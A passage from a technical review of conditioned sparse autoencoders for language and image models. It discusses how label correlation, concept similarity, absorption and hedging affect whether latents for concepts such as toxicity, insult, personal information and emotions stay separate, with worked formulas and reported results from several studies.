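The paper's main text labels the public autoencoder's row "pretraining" and presents the comparison as applying G-SAE early versus late. The fuller table in the appendix shows that this autoencoder had no concept labels. Its score of 0.991 is therefore the starting point for fine-tuning, not a result of conditioning from scratch.

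Fine-tuning improved FMS by 0.09 for the 24 personal information concepts, compared with 0.07 for toxicity and 0.09 for Shakespearean style. Personal information still had the lowest final FMS because it started lowest. Before fine-tuning, the public autoencoder's best latents detected it with an average accuracy of only 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the other two. These results suggest that conditioning 24 concepts at once worked about as well per concept as conditioning one.

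Personal information scored 0.33 after fine-tuning and 0.62 after training from scratch, mainly because the fine-tuned latents detected their own concepts less well. The best latent's accuracy was 0.76 after fine-tuning and 0.91 from scratch. The local part of FMS, which compares the best latent with the runner-up, was also lower after fine-tuning, at 0.08 compared with 0.39. That could suggest more entanglement, but rearranging the formula to get the runner-up's accuracy, $a_1 = a_0 - \text{local}/2$, gives about 0.72 in both cases.

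The runner-up improved from about 0.62 to 0.72 during fine-tuning, which did not happen for the two single concepts. Exposure to the personal-information text probably explains most of the increase, rather than leakage into neighbouring latents, because an ordinary autoencoder trained on that text without any labels had a runner-up at about 0.70.

Longer training is unlikely to close the gap. Going from 25 passes to 100 raised FMS only from 0.31 to 0.33, and a learning rate ten times lower also gave 0.33. A more plausible cause is averaging the label loss, which dilutes it. In a trained autoencoder, the reserved latents may already contribute to reconstruction, and a weak label loss has to pull them away from it, whereas in training from scratch they have no other function at first. Multiplying the label loss by 24 would test this explanation.

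A separate problem is that fine-tuning lowers the cross-entropy score, which measures how well the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. The score is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the result is as bad as deleting the activation. Fine-tuning on one concept lowered it by about 0.015. Fine-tuning on 24 lowered it by 0.094, about six times as much, though the drop per concept was only about 0.004. Stopping after 25 passes kept the score at 0.950 and still gave most of the improvement in FMS.

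Härle and colleagues did not fine-tune an autoencoder on the personal-information text without labels, so the damage could come from the text rather than the labels. Results from the autoencoders they trained from scratch suggest that the text matters. Without labels, the cross-entropy score was 0.814 for the autoencoder trained on toxicity data and only 0.572 for the one trained on personal information. Adding the 24 labels raised the second score to 0.688, but it also doubled the squared reconstruction error on the same benchmark, from 0.131 to 0.264. For toxicity, adding labels raised that error by only a quarter. It is therefore unclear whether the 24 labels harmed reconstruction, and neither measure separates the effect of the number of labels from the effect of the data.

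Averages over 24 concepts can also hide poor results for a few of them. Härle and colleagues describe one example in detail, the username "20jey.malov". In the ordinary autoencoder, the latents for usernames and e-mail addresses respond together or not at all. In G-SAE, only the username latent responds strongly. FMS for usernames is 0.68 in G-SAE, compared with 0.26 in the ordinary autoencoder. G-SAE separates given names from last names less cleanly, as the matrix of mean activations showed.

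### Seventy concepts in an image generator

Cassano and colleagues also fine-tuned an ordinary autoencoder, but they chose the latents differently. For each concept, they calculated each latent's share of the total activation when the concept is present and subtracted its share when the concept is absent. They assigned the concept to the latent with the largest difference. The labels come from the training prompts, each of which names an object, such as bears or flowers, and may add a style.

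If $T$ is the set of concepts in a prompt and $h_i$ is the encoder score of concept $i$'s latent before TopK, the label loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CA}} = -\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T}\log \sigma(h_i)$$

This label loss averages over only the one or two concepts present, not all 70, so it avoids the dilution in G-SAE. But it has no counterpart to SCAR's second term, which penalises a latent for responding when its concept is absent. An autoencoder in which all 70 latents were always strongly active would therefore have a very low label loss. Only reconstruction, TopK and a general penalty on activation could keep the cat latent off for dogs, and none of these uses the labels.

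A further term penalises correlation between object latents and style latents, covering $20 \times 50 = 1000$ pairs. It leaves out the 190 pairs of objects and 1,225 pairs of styles, although similar concepts are much more likely to be in the same group. Cassano and colleagues acknowledge that similar concepts within a group still interfere, and they suggest penalising more similar pairs more strongly. Label overlap is unlikely to cause the interference between objects, because each prompt names only one object.

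Conditioning made individual latents more selective. For flowers, the largest difference in activation share rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404. Through most of the image-generation process, a simple classifier using one latent per object was also almost as accurate as one using all the latents.

The main test was to erase a concept by reversing the sign of its latent's activation. When Cassano and colleagues erased an object, a classifier no longer recognised the object in 94.65% of images and still recognised the other objects in 91.39%. The figures for SAeUron, an earlier method based on an ordinary autoencoder, were 87.16% and 85.57%. Conditioning 70 concepts therefore worked better than conditioning none, but the comparison can't show whether conditioning 20 would have worked better than conditioning 70.

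One of their experiments keeps the autoencoder the same and varies only the number of concepts erased at once. With nine objects erased, erasure still succeeded in 92.4% of cases, but recognition of everything that should have remained was 60.9%, compared with an average of about 90% when they erased one object at a time. SAeUron did worse, at 48.4%. Latents that work well individually may therefore do considerable damage together.

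Cassano and colleagues expect that 20,000 or more concepts could become difficult to keep separate, and they consider this a bigger obstacle than the number of latents. They did not test that many concepts.

### Thousands of visual concepts

Kulkarni and colleagues came closer to that scale. They first trained an ordinary autoencoder with 65,536 latents on photographs. According to an automatic labelling method, it had latents for 3,445 of the 4,729 concepts on their list. They kept the 30,000 most useful latents, froze them, and added a conditioned latent for each listed concept that the kept latents did not cover. The final autoencoder had 32,169 latents, so about 2,170 were conditioned.

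Nobody had to label the photographs. CLIP measures how well an image matches a piece of text, so Kulkarni and colleagues used its scores for the concept names as labels. Write $\mathbf{c}_i$ for the encoder scores of concept $i$ over a batch of images and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}_i$ for CLIP's scores. After normalising both, they minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{C} \cos\!\big(\mathbf{c}_i^{\,3},\, \hat{\mathbf{y}}_i^{\,3}\big)$$

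where cubing each entry gives more weight to the images that match best. Each concept has its own term, and the terms are summed, so adding concepts doesn't weaken the labels for the existing ones. A second loss trains reconstruction. A third passes the reconstruction back through the encoder and trains the decoder so that the concept scores again agree with CLIP's. Each loss has its own optimiser, which keeps a large one from drowning out the others.

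The conditioned latents have a separate sparsity limit of five, so the encoder can detect all 2,170 concepts in an image, but at most five can contribute to the reconstruction through their decoder directions. Related concepts, such as fur, paws and a tail, compete for these five places when they occur in the same picture. Reconstruction was hardly affected overall. CLIP classified photographs with 73.78% accuracy from the new autoencoder's reconstructions and 74.07% from the original's.

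To measure interpretability, Kulkarni and colleagues compared each latent's activations with CLIP's scores for a list of concepts and recorded the best match. The average was 0.323 for the conditioned latents, 0.238 for the retained free latents and 0.154 for the original autoencoder. The new autoencoder as a whole also did better when evaluated with other image-and-text models, so its advantage doesn't depend on using CLIP for both training and evaluation.

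But this measure takes the best match from the whole list, so it can't show whether 2,170 concepts were kept apart. A latent meant for "paws" would score just as well if it had become a good latent for "fur", and two latents for the same concept could both score highly. CLIP's labels are another reason to doubt the separation, because its scores for related concepts probably rise and fall together, and the loss trains the latents to reproduce that pattern.

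Kulkarni and colleagues also removed the free latents and conditioned a latent for every concept on the list. This more than doubled the number of conditioned concepts, with the same image model and, apparently, the same training losses. The average match fell only slightly, from 0.323 to 0.308. The ordinary autoencoder had already found the added concepts, which Kulkarni and colleagues regard as easier to learn, so including them could have hidden a decline among the rest. Still, if the autoencoder lacked room to train thousands of latents together, the average would probably have fallen further.

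### Sets of concepts trained separately

Some larger collections of supervised concepts avoid the problem by never training the concepts together. *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) trains an ordinary autoencoder on an image generator's activations and freezes it. It then fits linear maps that turn the latents into a change in the activation. Each concept has its own map, fitted using 1,000 images, so adding one for beards can't alter the one for smiling.

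Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) use much larger sets, of 500 and 16,000 concepts, in *AxBench*, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models. Their supervised method, ReFT-r1, learns one direction for each concept from examples of that concept. They call these directions a supervised dictionary, but the directions don't share a sparsity budget and aren't trained together to reconstruct activations. Training 16,000 of them therefore doesn't show how many concepts a conditioned autoencoder can keep apart, just as training 16,000 linear probes wouldn't.

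Separate training removes interference between the losses, but the concepts can still overlap in the model. He and colleagues measured this overlap by using classifiers to compare the change in the intended attribute with the average change in other attributes. The ratio was about 4.5 for smiling but only 1.06 for a big nose, so making a nose bigger changed the other attributes, on average, almost as much as it changed the nose.

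## How related concepts share directions and labels

If concepts trained separately still interfere, the overlap must come from the labels, the language model or both. More text, or better-chosen text, can reduce overlap in the labels, but it can't move two directions apart inside a language model whose weights are frozen.

### Toxicity and insult in real labels

Perspective, an automatic scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. It defines an insult as an insulting, inflammatory or negative comment towards a person or group. Only the first definition depends on whether the comment is likely to drive people away, so a mild insult need not be toxic.

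In 2018, Jigsaw released 159,571 Wikipedia comments for a public competition, with human labels for toxicity and several subtypes:

| | Insult | Not an insult | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 7,344 | 7,950 | 15,294 |
| Not toxic | 533 | 143,744 | 144,277 |

The toxicity and insult labels have a correlation of 0.65. Insult is almost a special case of toxicity, since 93% of the insults are also toxic. By the formula given earlier, even perfect latents for these labels would have an FMS of at most 0.76 for toxicity and 0.56 for insult.

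The table also shows why a latent trained only on toxicity labels learns to detect insults. Insults occur in 48% of toxic comments but in only 0.4% of the others, so words that signal an insult are strong evidence of toxicity. On a test set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, a perfect insult detector would classify toxicity with 74% accuracy while missing every threat or obscenity that wasn't also an insult. If 80% of the toxic comments contained insults, its accuracy would be about 90%, and learning to detect the rest would reduce the label loss only slightly.

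Adding an insult latent does not remove the incentive. Suppose toxicity and insult have directions at right angles, so the model represents them quite separately. Reading the activation along each direction gives the strength of that concept plus some noise. Let both strengths have a variance of 1 and a correlation of $r$, and let the noise in each reading have a variance of $\sigma^2$. The best linear predictor of toxicity then uses both readings, and the weight on the insult reading, relative to the toxicity reading, is

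$$\frac{r\,\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2-r^2}$$

With $r = 0.65$ and noise as large as the signal ($\sigma^2 = 1$), the weight is 0.41. It falls to 0.10 when $\sigma^2 = 0.1$. The toxicity latent therefore responds to insults because they help correct for noise in its own reading. More training data with the same correlation won't remove this response, because it is part of the best solution for that data.

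The weight is zero if $r$ is zero, so a researcher can remove the incentive by making the labels independent in training, as they are in testing. Taking equal numbers from all four cells of the table would leave 2,132 comments, because there are only 533 non-toxic insults. That is fewer than the 4,097 parameters in one encoder row and its bias for Llama 3 8B. Counting the rare comments more heavily keeps the whole dataset, but the result depends heavily on the 533 non-toxic insults, some of which are probably labelling mistakes.

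### Whether toxicity is several concepts

No published experiment appears to have conditioned toxicity and insult as separate latents in one autoencoder. Härle and colleagues had suitable data but used only the toxicity scores. They trained their toxicity latent on RealToxicityPrompts, in which Perspective, an automated classifier, scored every prompt for toxicity, insult, profanity and threat.

Their suggestion that toxicity scores low because it combines several sub-concepts is therefore untested. Their evidence is that the local part of FMS for toxicity rises from 0.14 after removing one latent to 0.27 after removing five. They take this as a sign that the additional latents detect parts of the concept.

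However, the near-doubling for toxicity is due in large part to its low starting score. The increase is 0.13, only slightly more than for Shakespearean style, which rises from 0.34 to 0.45 and which Härle and colleagues don't describe as a bundle. The score for personal information rises from 0.39 to 0.47. The second latent that responds only to swear words is better evidence because it identifies one of the parts, but it doesn't show that separate latents for profanity, insult and threat would each score well.

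### The noise cost of separating similar directions

If two concepts have similar directions in the model, separating them costs some sensitivity even when their labels are independent, as in the earlier example with a cosine of 0.8. To work out the cost for any cosine $\rho$ between the directions $\mathbf{u}_T$ and $\mathbf{u}_I$ (again of length 1), suppose the rest of the activation acts as noise with a variance of $\sigma^2$ in every direction. An encoder row $\mathbf{w}$ that reads toxicity at full strength and ignores insult has to satisfy

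$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{u}_T = 1, \qquad \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{u}_I = 0$$

Many rows do so, and the shortest one picks up the least noise. It is found by subtracting from $\mathbf{u}_T$ the part that lies along $\mathbf{u}_I$ and rescaling the result:

$$\mathbf{w} = \frac{\mathbf{u}_T-\rho\,\mathbf{u}_I}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad \|\mathbf{w}\|^2 = \frac{1-2\rho^2+\rho^2}{(1-\rho^2)^2} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

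The noise in the reading has variance $\sigma^2\|\mathbf{w}\|^2$, so removing the cross-talk multiplies the variance by $1/(1-\rho^2)$, compared with a row that points along $\mathbf{u}_T$ and leaves the cross-talk in. This factor is 1.33 for a cosine of 0.5 and 5.3 for a cosine of 0.9.

The same calculation works for more concepts. If $C$ concepts all have a cosine of $\rho$ with one another, and each row has to ignore the other $C-1$, the factor becomes

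$$\frac{1+(C-2)\rho}{(1-\rho)\,\big(1+(C-1)\rho\big)}$$

| Cosine between every pair | 2 concepts | 6 concepts | 24 concepts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.71 | 1.92 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.78 | 4.20 | 4.79 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 8.36 | 9.59 | 10 |

Relatedness affects the variance much more than the number of concepts does. Going from two concepts to 24 at a cosine of 0.5 raises the variance by 44%, while raising the cosine from 0.5 to 0.9 with two concepts almost quadruples it. For a fixed cosine, the variance stays below twice its value for two concepts, however many equally similar concepts a researcher adds.

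How much a factor of 5 matters depends on the initial noise. In the earlier estimate for a dictionary of SCAR's size, with 20 strong latents and about 2,000 weak ones, the interference had a standard deviation of 0.08. Separating a pair with a cosine of 0.9 raises this to 0.18. A threshold of 0.5 would then be 2.7 standard deviations away, so noise would cross it about 0.3% of the time. With a cosine of 0.99, that rises to about 19%. By this estimate, only concepts with nearly identical directions would be very hard to separate, though real interference may be larger and less random.

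Training may leave some cross-talk between two concepts if few training texts contain one without the other, because the label loss balances errors from cross-talk against errors from noise. Label overlap and similarity can therefore reinforce each other.

Label overlap also makes the decoder directions harder to learn. If a researcher estimates the directions of toxicity and insult by regressing activations on the two labels, a label correlation of $r$ multiplies the variance of each estimated direction by $1/(1-r^2)$, the same expression as before but with a different correlation. For Jigsaw's 0.65, the factor is 1.73, so the researcher would need 73% more comments to match the precision of uncorrelated labels. More comments would not reduce the extra noise from similar directions.

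### Neighbouring labels

The weak responses between given names and last names in G-SAE could come from similar directions or from names that can be either, such as "Thomas". Härle and colleagues interpret them as evidence that the autoencoder detects a relation between the concepts.

Similar directions would produce weak responses to unambiguous names too. Comparing the responses to ambiguous and unambiguous names would therefore help decide between the two explanations, as would measuring the cosine between the directions.

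The ordinary autoencoder did much worse on the same data. For IP addresses, usernames and phone numbers, it needed more than 750 latents to match the accuracy of one conditioned latent. The conditioned latents identified these strings well even though many of them look alike, so similarity among the concepts evidently did not prevent useful separation.

### How much emotions share

M-SCAR's six emotions may be a harder case. Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). If a language model represented emotions only by these two quantities, all six directions would lie in one plane. No linear row could then respond to one emotion and output zero for the other five, because a row that outputs zero for two non-parallel directions in a plane outputs zero for the whole plane.

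In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) found that emotions share a space of few dimensions in Llama 3.1 and two other model families. They used neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions, averaged each sentence's activations and found the directions in which these averages varied most. Some of their comparisons use a 50-dimensional subspace, which is small next to the 4096 dimensions of a Llama 3.1 8B activation but has more than enough dimensions for six emotions.

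They also found that each emotion's direction in the rewritten sentences was similar to its direction in eight collections of human-written text, covering five languages, with an average cosine between 0.83 and 0.94. These cosines compare each emotion with itself, so they don't show how similar two emotions are. Linear classifiers restricted to the subspace averaged only 39% to 47% accuracy on the human-written texts, so the emotions are far from cleanly separated there, although differences in how the collections were labelled may account for some of the errors.

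*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) gives more detailed results for six versions of Google's Gemma 2. The study used 205,200 short stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to depict 171 emotions. Each emotion's vector is the average activation for its stories minus the average for all stories, with directions that are prominent in neutral dialogues removed.

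In all six models, the direction along which the emotion vectors varied most followed valence. It accounted for 27% to 32% of the variance, and its correlation with human ratings was between 0.71 and 0.78. The second direction accounted for 13% to 14% and followed arousal, though less closely than the first followed valence. Together they explain 40% to 45% of the variance, so more than half of the variation among the emotions lies in other directions. In the base models, the first direction's share fell from 31.6% in the smallest to 26.7% in the largest, so larger models may make emotions slightly easier to tell apart.

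Hollowell then sorted the emotions into ten families by similarity. Between seven and eight of an emotion's ten nearest neighbours belonged to its own family, but the family boundaries changed with the random seed. Six emotions from different families should therefore be easier to separate than six from one family, so the number of emotions alone is a poor measure of how hard they are to separate.

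These vectors may understate how similar the emotions are in a conditioned latent's input, because subtracting the average of all the stories removes whatever the emotions have in common. If the negative examples for a joy latent are mostly neutral texts, that common part helps distinguish joy from the negatives, so the latent may learn it and respond to other emotions too. Using texts with other emotions as negative examples would make this less likely.

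Emotions whose representations lie close together can still be told apart. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), joy, love and gratitude form one cluster and sadness, anger and disgust another, in both Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Classifiers that distinguished two emotions at a time averaged more than 90% accuracy at every layer of Gemma, but between about 55% and 89% in Mistral, depending on the layer. The choice of model and layer may therefore matter as much as the choice of emotions. A latent in M-SCAR has a harder task than these classifiers because it should stay off for all five other emotions.

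### A controlled test of label overlap

The studies of emotions measure similarity but don't vary it, and real datasets differ in many ways besides label overlap. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller and colleagues varied overlap directly by generating their own sentences from a grammar, a set of rules with lists of words to fill in. Every sentence has four labelled concepts:

| Concept | Possible values |
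|---|---|
| Voice | Active, passive |
| Tense | Present, past |
| Sentiment | Positive, neutral, negative |
| Domain | News, science, fantasy, other |

For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is in the active voice and present tense, positive, and about science. The grammar produced 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. The concepts were independent by default. To correlate two of them, Mueller and colleagues increased the share of positive sentences among those about science, targeting correlations of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0.

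The experiment used Pythia 70M, a very small language model, and Gemma 2 2B to process the sentences, without changing either model. Their representations of science and positive sentiment therefore stayed the same, and only the overlap in the data changed. The number of concepts stayed at four.

For each correlation, they trained several kinds of autoencoder without labels, including ReLU, TopK and SpADE. SpADE activates latents according to their distance from the input and can represent concepts with more irregular shapes. They trained each kind on the middle layer of each model for 10,000 steps, with three random seeds. For comparison, they used labels to fit a linear probe to each value of each concept.

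They scored the results with MCC, which, as shown earlier, can rise with label correlation even when the latents are completely merged. To avoid this, they chose the best latent for each concept on the training sentences and scored it on test sentences in which the concepts were independent. A method that separates the concepts should get the same high score however strongly those concepts are correlated in training.

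Probes and SpADE kept steady scores up to a correlation of 0.5 and then got worse. Probes scored highest of all methods up to 0.9, usually by a wide margin, but dropped sharply after that. TopK and sparse shift autoencoders scored highest among the methods without labels, ahead of SpADE. Only sparse shift autoencoders kept level scores up to 1.0.

Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment with past tense and passive voice as the correlated pair and found similar results, including the probes' sharp drop. This makes it less likely that the pattern depends on something peculiar to science and positive sentiment.

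The probes are the best guide to conditioned latents, because SCAR's label loss is the same as a probe's. If conditioned latents behave like probes, moderate label overlap should do little harm and very strong overlap should do a lot. But Jigsaw's correlation of 0.65 between toxicity and insult falls between 0.5 and 0.9, a range Mueller and colleagues did not test. The generated sentences are also much simpler than real comments, and a conditioned latent, unlike a probe, has to help with reconstruction.

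If two yes/no labels are each positive half the time and have correlation $r$, they differ on a fraction $(1-r)/2$ of the inputs. This is 25% at a correlation of 0.5, 5% at 0.9 and none at 1.0. The concepts in the experiment are less evenly split, so these figures are only approximate for them, but they show how quickly the inputs that distinguish two concepts become scarce as the correlation rises.

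### Learning from differences between texts

Sparse shift autoencoders do better with correlated concepts because they learn from pairs of texts. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) subtract one text's activation from the other's and train the autoencoder to reconstruct the difference. A constraint keeps the number of active latents small, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct each difference with as few changes as possible.

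If a positive and a negative sentence are both about science, subtracting one's representation from the other's cancels the science component and leaves only the change in sentiment. An autoencoder with a pure sentiment latent can reconstruct this difference with one active latent, while one whose latents mix sentiment and science needs two. Such pairs therefore favour separate latents, even if most positive sentences in the dataset are about science.

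Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the best solution gives each concept its own latent. They assume that the model represents concepts linearly, that each concept sometimes changes while any other stays the same, and that the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

The last condition matters because merging two concepts into one latent can otherwise reduce the number of active latents. Suppose both concepts are either on or off, and a "positive science" latent replaces the science latent. A pair in which both concepts switch on together then needs one active latent instead of two, but a pair in which only science changes needs two instead of one. With balanced labels and random pairs, the merged version uses fewer latents on average once the correlation between the concepts exceeds one third. But if the concepts vary in strength, a pair in which they change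 by different amounts needs two latents either way, and merging loses its advantage.

The proof can't explain the result at a correlation of 1.0, although Mueller and colleagues say the theory predicts it. If science and positive sentiment always occur together, neither ever changes alone. The paper describes changing the mix of sentiments only within science sentences, so positive sentences about news or fantasy may have remained and let the autoencoder separate the concepts.

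Another weakness of the comparison with other methods is that Mueller and colleagues trained sparse shift autoencoders on the final layer of each model and the other designs on the middle layer. The other designs tended to do worse on the final layer in pilot tests, so this choice probably didn't put them at a disadvantage. But the sparse shift autoencoders' steady scores may come partly from the layer, not just from using differences.

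Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues report a similar advantage in their own tests on single words, using the final layer of Gemma 2 2B. The table gives the MCC for two datasets with two changing concepts each:

| Method | Uncorrelated concepts | Correlated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse shift autoencoder | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Linear probe | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Public autoencoder for Gemma | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| TopK autoencoder | 0.83 | 0.55 |

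Besides correlation, the datasets differ in how many concepts can change within a pair, with both able to change in the uncorrelated dataset but at most one in the correlated dataset. Each correlated pair therefore isolates a single concept, which is about the easiest case for learning from differences. On four datasets of more natural text, covering truthfulness, sycophancy, refusal and biographies, the probes scored higher than the sparse shift autoencoders, though only slightly for truthfulness.

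A researcher with labels could choose such pairs deliberately. A toxic insult and a toxic threat that contains no insult share the toxicity label but differ in the insult label, so the general toxicity signal should largely cancel in their difference. The two comments would also differ in topic, wording and the presence of a threat, so isolating the insult direction would require many varied pairs. Jigsaw's data has 7,344 toxic insults and 7,950 toxic comments that aren't insults, which can form millions of pairs, although reusing the same comments adds less information than collecting new ones.

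## How reconstruction and sparsity merge or split related concepts

Well-chosen pairs of texts can help an autoencoder tell toxicity from insult, but most of its training loss does not use labels. The reconstruction and sparsity terms favour latents that rebuild the activation accurately with as little latent activity as possible, and related concepts often don't get one latent each as a result. In ordinary autoencoders, this has three known effects. A wider dictionary may replace one toxicity latent with several narrower ones (splitting). An insult latent may include the toxicity direction, so that the toxicity latent stays off for insults (absorption). A dictionary with too few latents may mix toxicity and insult in one latent (hedging).

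### Splitting

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied how autoencoders represent the first letter of a token, because the correct letter is always known. They mainly used Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. In one autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, they found two latents for tokens starting with L, one for the capital letter and one for the lower-case letter. They don't consider this a serious problem, since both latents are easy to find and either level of detail can be useful.

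Splitting matters more when a researcher relies on a single latent. If a wider dictionary has separate latents for insults, threats and obscenities but none for toxicity in general, suppressing one leaves the others untouched. Goyal, Rathi and colleagues found signs of this in Gemma 2 2B in *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025). They compared autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents at two layers, each time subtracting the direction of the toxicity latent that worked best. The model then continued 1,199 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. An automatic classifier rated the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.062 higher with the wider autoencoder.

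When Goyal and colleagues instead subtracted the sum of the wider autoencoder's toxicity directions, the difference shrank to 0.01. This is consistent with toxicity having split into parts. But they don't report trying a sum with the narrower autoencoder, so some of the improvement may come simply from using several directions.

Conditioning largely solves this problem for the chosen concept, because the labels require one latent to respond to all toxic text. Free latents may still represent parts of the concept, but this doesn't harm detection.

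### Absorption

Suppose every insult is toxic, and toxicity and insult have perpendicular unit directions $\mathbf{u}_T$ and $\mathbf{u}_I$. Ignoring everything else in the text, the activation is $\mathbf{u}_T$ for a threat and $\mathbf{u}_T + \mathbf{u}_I$ for an insult. With one latent for each direction, reconstructing an insult takes two active latents. But if the insult latent instead has the combined direction $(\mathbf{u}_T + \mathbf{u}_I)/\sqrt{2}$, it can reconstruct an insult by itself. The toxicity latent is then needed only for toxic comments that aren't insults.

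The next table compares the two solutions on the invented dataset from earlier, in which 60 of 100 toxic comments are insults.

| | One latent per concept | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents on the 60 insults | 120 | 60 |
| Active latents on the other 40 toxic comments | 40 | 40 |
| Sum of all latent values | 160 | 125 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Absorption therefore reduces the number of active latents by 37.5% and the sum of their values by 22%, without loss of accuracy. An encoder can easily implement it with a toxicity row equal to $\mathbf{u}_T - \mathbf{u}_I$, which gives a score of 1 for a threat and 0 for an insult.

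The gain in sparsity from absorption depends on how often the concepts occur together, and similar directions can reduce it. When the directions have a cosine of 0.8, absorption lowers the sum of the latent values on an insult from 2 to 1.90, whereas at right angles it lowers the sum to 1.41. The number of active latents falls from two to one in both cases. So containment and label overlap favour absorption, and representational similarity does not add to the effect.

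Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a toy experiment. They generated activations from four features with directions at right angles in 50 dimensions, and trained an autoencoder with four latents. One feature was present 25% of the time and the other three 5% of the time each. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all of them. They then made one of the rare features occur only together with the common one, still 5% of the time. The common feature's latent stayed off whenever that rare feature was present, and the rare feature's latent output included both features' directions. The other two features were unaffected.

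The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 2B. One latent at layer 3 detected tokens starting with S fairly well, but it did not respond to "short", and a separate latent for that word responded instead. The cosine between the "short" latent's direction and that of a linear probe for the letter S was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Setting it to zero affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent did. Removing the S component from the latent's direction beforehand eliminated this effect, which is good evidence that the "short" latent carried the information about the letter.

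To measure absorption more widely, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but the letter's own latents missed. They counted absorption when one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. They found it in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser ones. The true rate is probably higher, because this count excludes cases where the letter latent responds weakly or where several latents share the absorption.

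### When the sparsity budget is wrong

Absorption has a much larger advantage when too few latents can be active. If only one can be active in the example above, an autoencoder with separate latents has to leave out one of the two directions on every insult. Its squared error is then 1 per insult, or 60 in total, while absorption still reconstructs everything exactly. If two latents can be active, both solutions have zero error. But a real activation contains many other concepts, so absorption can still help by using one fewer active latent, which leaves room for another concept.

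In the first-letter experiments, the letter latents in the sparsest autoencoders rarely responded to the wrong tokens but missed many of the right ones. With many active latents, they missed fewer but responded to more wrong tokens. The best balance was at about 25 to 50 active latents per token in the first half of Gemma's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues caution against treating these numbers as optimal because results varied from letter to letter.

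Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained more than 200 autoencoders with between 20 and 1,000 active latents per token, and also found less absorption when more latents were active. They suspect that a tight limit forces several concepts into each active latent. SCAR and G-SAE allow 2,048 active latents, about twice the maximum in *SAEBench*, so their limit should do little to encourage absorption. If the first-letter results carry over, their free latents are more likely to respond too broadly than too narrowly. Absorption would be a greater risk in ProbeSAE, which allows only 50 active latents.

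### Hedging

Now suppose the dictionary has room for only one latent to cover both concepts. Let the latent have the value 1 on every toxic comment and write $\mathbf{u}_T + b\,\mathbf{u}_I$, where $b$ is the amount of insult mixed in. On the 40 toxic comments that aren't insults, the squared error is $b^2$ each, and on the 60 insults it is $(1-b)^2$ each. The total is

$$40\,b^2 + 60\,(1-b)^2$$

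A pure toxicity direction, with $b = 0$, has an error of 60. The best choice is $b = 0.6$, the share of toxic comments that are insults, which lowers the error to 24. Letting the latent be more active on insults lowers the error further, to about 17. So in this setting, the pure direction is never the best one if any toxic comments are insults.

*Feature Hedging* (2025), by Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, shows the effect in a toy model where two features are fairly weakly correlated. The second feature was present 20% of the time when the first was present and 10% of the time when it was absent. An autoencoder too narrow for both features mixed them when the sparsity penalty was 0.001, but learned only the first when the penalty was 0.1. A mixed latent also responds when only the second feature is present, so it is active slightly more often, which a strong penalty discourages. With enough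 latents for both features, the autoencoder separated them despite the correlation.

Widening the dictionary makes hedging less likely but absorption more likely. Even very large dictionaries may be too narrow to avoid hedging, as suggested by the lack of features for some London boroughs in the largest autoencoder trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

### What labels change

The label loss directly penalizes absorption. If SCAR's toxicity latent assigns an insult a 0.02 probability of being toxic, that comment adds 3.9 to the label loss, compared with 0.02 if the probability is 0.98. Training with labels also removes the advantage of absorption, because once the toxicity latent is on for insults, an insult latent that writes both the insult and toxicity directions would add the toxicity direction a second time and increase the reconstruction error.

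The example sentences from Härle and colleagues fit this account, because the conditioned toxicity latent stays active on swear words. If the free latent for swearing had absorbed it, it would have been inactive on those words. However, there are only a handful of example sentences.

G-SAE may be an exception if its toxicity latent has already dropped out of the top $k$ on insults, because its label term then has no effect on those inputs. This is unlikely with a budget of 2,048, but it could happen when someone fine-tunes an existing small-budget autoencoder in which absorption may already have happened.

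The labels determine only when a conditioned latent is active. Its decoder direction still depends on reconstruction, so hedging can occur. If the toxicity latent has the value 1 on all toxic comments and no other latent represents insults, the calculation above applies, and the best decoder direction is again $\mathbf{u}_T + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}_I$. The latent could then detect toxicity perfectly while its direction contained a large insult component.

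Conditioning a second latent on insult would correct this. When both latents match their labels, the error is zero only if the toxicity latent writes $\mathbf{u}_T$ and the insult latent writes $\mathbf{u}_I$. Adding a related concept can therefore make the existing latent's direction purer, even if it also crowds the dictionary. A free latent for insults would help in the same way, but training is not guaranteed to produce one.

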